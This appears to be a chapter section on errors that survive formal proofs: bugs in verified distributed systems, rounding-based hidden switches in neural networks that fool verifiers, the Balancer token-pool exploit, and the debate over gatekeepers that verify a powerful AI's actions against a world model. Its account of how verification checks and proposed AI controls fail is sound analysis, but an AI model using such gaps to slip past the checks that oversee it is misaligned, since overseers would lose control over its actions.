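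## Errors that survive a proof, and the dispute over larger guarantees

A program with a valid proof can still fail. An assumption behind the proof may be false, the proof tool may have a bug, or the specification may leave out a rule that matters. Researchers and auditors have documented cases of all three. In one, thieves took more than $100 million from software that a prover had checked.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

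A bank that caps an agent's total payments would probably keep the running total on several computers, so that the cap still works if one of them fails. Programs that keep such copies consistent are notoriously hard to write, which made them an attractive target for verification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement.

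| Where the bugs were | Bugs | Bugs that the researchers' test toolkit detects |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |
| Layer that connects the program to the network and disk | 11 | 10 |
| Specifications | 2 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 2 |

Most of the bugs in the connecting layer came from false assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network returns a complete request, so a request that arrived in pieces crashed the server. Chapar applied an update again if the network delivered it twice, which could overwrite newer data. Verdi also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

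Testing is good at finding such bugs if testers deliberately break the assumptions. The toolkit duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and returns false errors from the operating system. It missed one bug in this layer, which appeared only when a recovering computer was more than 500,000 requests behind. Another computer then ran out of stack memory while listing the missing requests. The code came from a verified function, but the proof did not cover memory use.

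The tool bugs were more alarming. IronFleet's solver came with incompatible files and crashed when it started. The tool that ran the solver read a summary showing no errors and ignored the crash report that followed, so it accepted every program, including those with plainly false claims. Engineers can catch this in a minute by giving the tool a false claim and checking that the tool rejects it.

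IronFleet's specification also did not require each request to take effect only once. The code removed duplicate requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. In a payment system, the same change could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this property.

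For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked well on the part they covered, which is also the part programmers find hardest.

### Proof tools that get neural networks wrong

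Rocq and Lean check every proof with a small kernel, but most neural network verifiers have no equivalent. Their users have to trust the whole tool, including its arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. In the 64-bit format, the answer is 1.

Verifiers usually prove statements about how a network would behave if it computed with exact numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding on a real computer can invalidate such a guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used rounding to build a hidden switch by adding the sum above to a network that reads handwritten digits. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and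 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. All eight verifiers they tested missed switches of this kind.

Other switches depended on the order in which the computer adds numbers. That order can vary with the processor, the software library and even the number of images in a batch. One of these switches never came on in any of the eight set-ups the researchers tried, and no verifier detected it.

A hospital would quickly notice the 32-bit switch if it ran a few hundred test images on the device it planned to use, because almost every answer would be wrong. It would miss the switch if it ran the same test on the developer's 64-bit computer. A switch that depends on a rare order of addition could go unnoticed in both tests and turn on after a software update. However, someone has to plant these switches, and in an honestly built network, rounding should change the answer only for inputs that are already very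 close to the boundary between two answers.

Engineers can reduce the problem by using networks that calculate with whole numbers, as the 2020 paper suggests. Szász and colleagues add that bound propagation is reliable if the device always adds in the same order and the verifier exactly matches that order and the device's rounding. *TorchLean* (2026), a Lean framework for proofs about networks, makes the number format an explicit part of the model, so a reader can at least see which arithmetic the proof assumes.

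Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. For this reason, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks with 206 known counterexamples hidden in them. A verifier that reports a proof for any of those 206 cases is wrong.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the last two competitions, reported false proofs for ten of them in one of its modes. NeuralSAT failed on the same ten. Both relied on a library that mishandled some layers that average neighbouring values, so their agreement was no evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. A 2023 version of Marabou, the solver behind the vancomycin proof, reported 29 false proofs, and its developers could only guess at the cause. The 2024 version reported none, but it no longer accepted the type of network involved in 19 of the 29.

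Testing the networks would not have exposed these errors, because Zhou and colleagues kept only counterexamples that strong automated attacks had failed to find. In the two networks they examined more closely, these counterexamples were typically less than 0.001 (on a scale from −1 to 1) away from inputs the network classified correctly. A patient's data would rarely fall in such a narrow region by chance, but an attacker who knew about the region could exploit it.

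Results from the 2026 competition suggest that wrong answers are still common. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Their totals ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards ten for a right one.

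Rounding makes even the judging of verification competitions difficult. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that were slightly outside the permitted range, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges could count both as correct. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to lie exactly within the range. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would remove much of the need to trust the tool.

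### What auditors had checked at Balancer

Balancer runs pools for exchanging digital tokens on several blockchains. On 3 November 2025, thieves exploited a rounding error in version 2 of its contracts. They took $121.1 million, and rescuers protected or recovered $45.7 million, according to Balancer's final figures, cited in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give an example of the error. The pool multiplied each amount by an exchange rate of about 1.058 and rounded the result down to a whole unit. Someone who took out 17 units should have paid for 17.99 but paid for only 17, a discount of 5.5%. Most tokens contain a billion billion units, so the error is negligible in a normal trade.

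The thieves made the error matter by first trading the pool almost empty. They did not need to own any of the pool's shares at the start, because Balancer let them owe the shares until the end of a batch of trades. They then repeated the cheap trade many times. Each repetition lowered the pool's calculated value, until they could buy the shares they owed for very little and keep the difference.

Four firms had audited parts of version 2, some of them several times. Balancer's list of these audits warns that developers changed some contracts afterwards. The history of the relevant reviews is as follows:

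| Date | Event | Connection with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2021 | OpenZeppelin and Trail of Bits review the core contract and the first pools | These pools do not use exchange rates, so the flaw is absent |
| April 2021 | Certora reviews the core contract | No pools in this review |
| July to September 2021 | Balancer adds exchange rates to new types of pool | The flaw appears |
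| August to September 2021 | OpenZeppelin reviews changes to older pools | The new types are outside its assignment |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits reviews newer pools | It reports the rounding problem but cannot tell how serious it is |
| June to September 2022 | Certora verifies the type of pool that thieves later attacked | It proves other rules |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits reviews the same type | Its assignment excludes the library for the pool's arithmetic |

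Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) describes Balancer's contracts as "correct with respect to the formal rules". Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains two of those rules: the users' shares never add up to more than the total supply, and nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool. Neither rule limits how little a trader can pay in an exchange, so the hackers could empty the pools without breaking either one.

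Certora has since identified two rules that would have caught the error. One is that exchanging a token for another and back again never leaves the trader with more than before. The other is that no user's action lowers the value of a share. But writing these rules in 2022 might not have been enough, because Certora had made the proofs easier by replacing the pool's arithmetic with a simpler description, which can hide small rounding errors. Even for version 3 of Balancer, the full code was too complex for Certora's prover, so Certora proved the first rule on a simplified pool and added tests.

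Ordinary tests would probably have missed the flaw, because the loss is too small to notice at normal amounts. In 2021, Trail of Bits recommended fuzzing every calculation to check that it rounds in the right direction. The firm's *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) still describes fuzzing as the most effective test for such rules. A fuzzer could have tried a nearly empty pool, but it would have needed the same missing rule to flag the result as wrong. Developers might also have dismissed a loss of one unit as trivial.

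A simpler safeguard could have helped even if no one understood the rounding. Trail of Bits recommends secondary controls, such as limits on how fast money can leave and the ability to pause a contract. According to SecurityWeek, the attack mainly affected pools that were past the period in which Balancer could pause them.

AI can help people write missing rules, but it can also produce rules that look right and mean something else. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared *x* to be a whole number, but no whole-number power of 3 equals 5. Because the assumption can never be true, Lean accepts any conclusion from it, including 51. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning.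 Engineers can catch impossible assumptions by using a solver to look for a case that satisfies them, but a careful reader still has to check for other changes of meaning.

### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

Balancer's missing rule concerned a small program with exact arithmetic. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed guarantees for far larger systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Under their proposal, a powerful AI would act only through a gatekeeper that checks its actions against a model of the world.

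The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how actions affect the AI's surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that, according to the model, an action meets the specification. Suppose an AI plans tomorrow's switching for a national grid. The gatekeeper would calculate an upper limit on the probability of a blackout under the plan, and allow the plan only if that limit was below, say, one in a million. Otherwise the grid would follow a conventional plan.

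A specification can also compare the plan with doing nothing. This matters for a grid, where some risk of a blackout exists whatever the AI does. The gatekeeper could require that the plan add no more than a stated amount to that risk.

A run-time guard works in much the same way, but it only has to predict a few quantities, such as the water level in a tank. A gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI would need a model of everything the AI might affect, including people's health and the economy.

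In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that nobody can model bodies, economies or societies well enough for strong proofs, and that the best available guarantees would cover rough approximations over short periods. The examples from medicine and finance support him. Even the simple model behind the vancomycin proof unrealistically assumed that patients swallow the drug, and nobody has a trusted model of a stock market.

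Experience with computer chips also supports part of the objection. Chips are entirely man-made and have exact designs, and their designers have used formal verification for decades. Yet designers mostly prove that individual parts are correct, such as the circuit that divides numbers, and rely on simulation for the complete chip. Supporters of larger proofs reply that the designers must already have reasons to think the whole chip works, and that AI could help turn those reasons into a proof. That is plausible for a chip, but nobody has a comparable design for an economy.

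### How far the replies reach

Supporters can avoid much of the problem by restricting the AI to bounded domains. An AI that controls a pump, a valve or a railway signal affects the world mainly through a few measurable quantities that engineers can already model well. This approach works for many decisions in hospitals and infrastructure. It does not help with an AI that writes software, advises politicians or runs a company, because its actions can affect almost anything.

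Another reply is to ask for a probability instead of certainty. A patient model doesn't have to predict every patient exactly if it gives realistic odds. But the calculated probability is only as good as the model, as a simple inequality makes clear:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

If a proof limits the first term to one in a million, but the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, the limit on the total is still about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it. Engineers would need about 3 million independent cases without a failure to show by testing that the model fails in fewer than one case in a million, so they still face the kind of testing problem the proof was supposed to avoid.

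Engineers can instead use a conservative model, which covers a range of possibilities, and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. The first guard for anaesthetics that Yousefi and colleagues built worked this way, and it left most of the simulated patients without adequate anaesthesia. For an economy, the range of plausible responses is so wide that a gatekeeper using such a model might reject every useful action.

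Monitoring can catch a false assumption while the system runs, as it does in GlucOS. It needs a sensor, a safe fallback and enough time to switch to it. It works poorly when harm is sudden, irreversible or delayed by years. If an AI's economic plan slowly weakens a country's banks, the data may match the model until the crisis begins.

These replies work best together and in a narrow domain. For example, a grid operator could use a conservative model of demand, calculate a probability of failure and monitor whether the lines respond as expected. None of the replies gives a general-purpose AI a reliable model of society, so Dickson's objection remains strong against the largest version of the proposal.

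### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple had a chance to test the idea as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a British research programme run by ARIA. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, clinical trials and telecoms. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The programme later turned from physical applications to cybersecurity.

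In May 2026 Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, published a revised thesis. ARIA now considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. It also moved £18 million set aside for training specialised AI models into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Ordinary frontier models had improved faster than the original plan assumed.

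The tools are meant to support much of what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. They should be able to describe physical systems that contain neural networks, and to represent uncertainty even when nobody can assign it a probability. People would still review the specifications and assumptions, and monitoring software would compare the model with incoming observations. The thesis also describes a design much like the Simplex architecture.

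The thesis contains no results from the energy, clinical-trial or telecoms projects. ARIA cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, as evidence that the approach can work. There, formally verified software such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter. This is good evidence about software, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict how a patient or a market will respond to an AI's decisions.

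The change of plan does not settle the dispute, because ARIA gave reasons other than a failure to model the physical world. But starting with cybersecurity postpones the hardest test, since processors and programming languages are much easier to describe exactly than patients. ARIA plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as its tools improve, though the programme ends in late 2027. For epidemics, the climate and the economy, the thesis suggests that researchers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of proving it correct, and so concedes much of Dickson's point.
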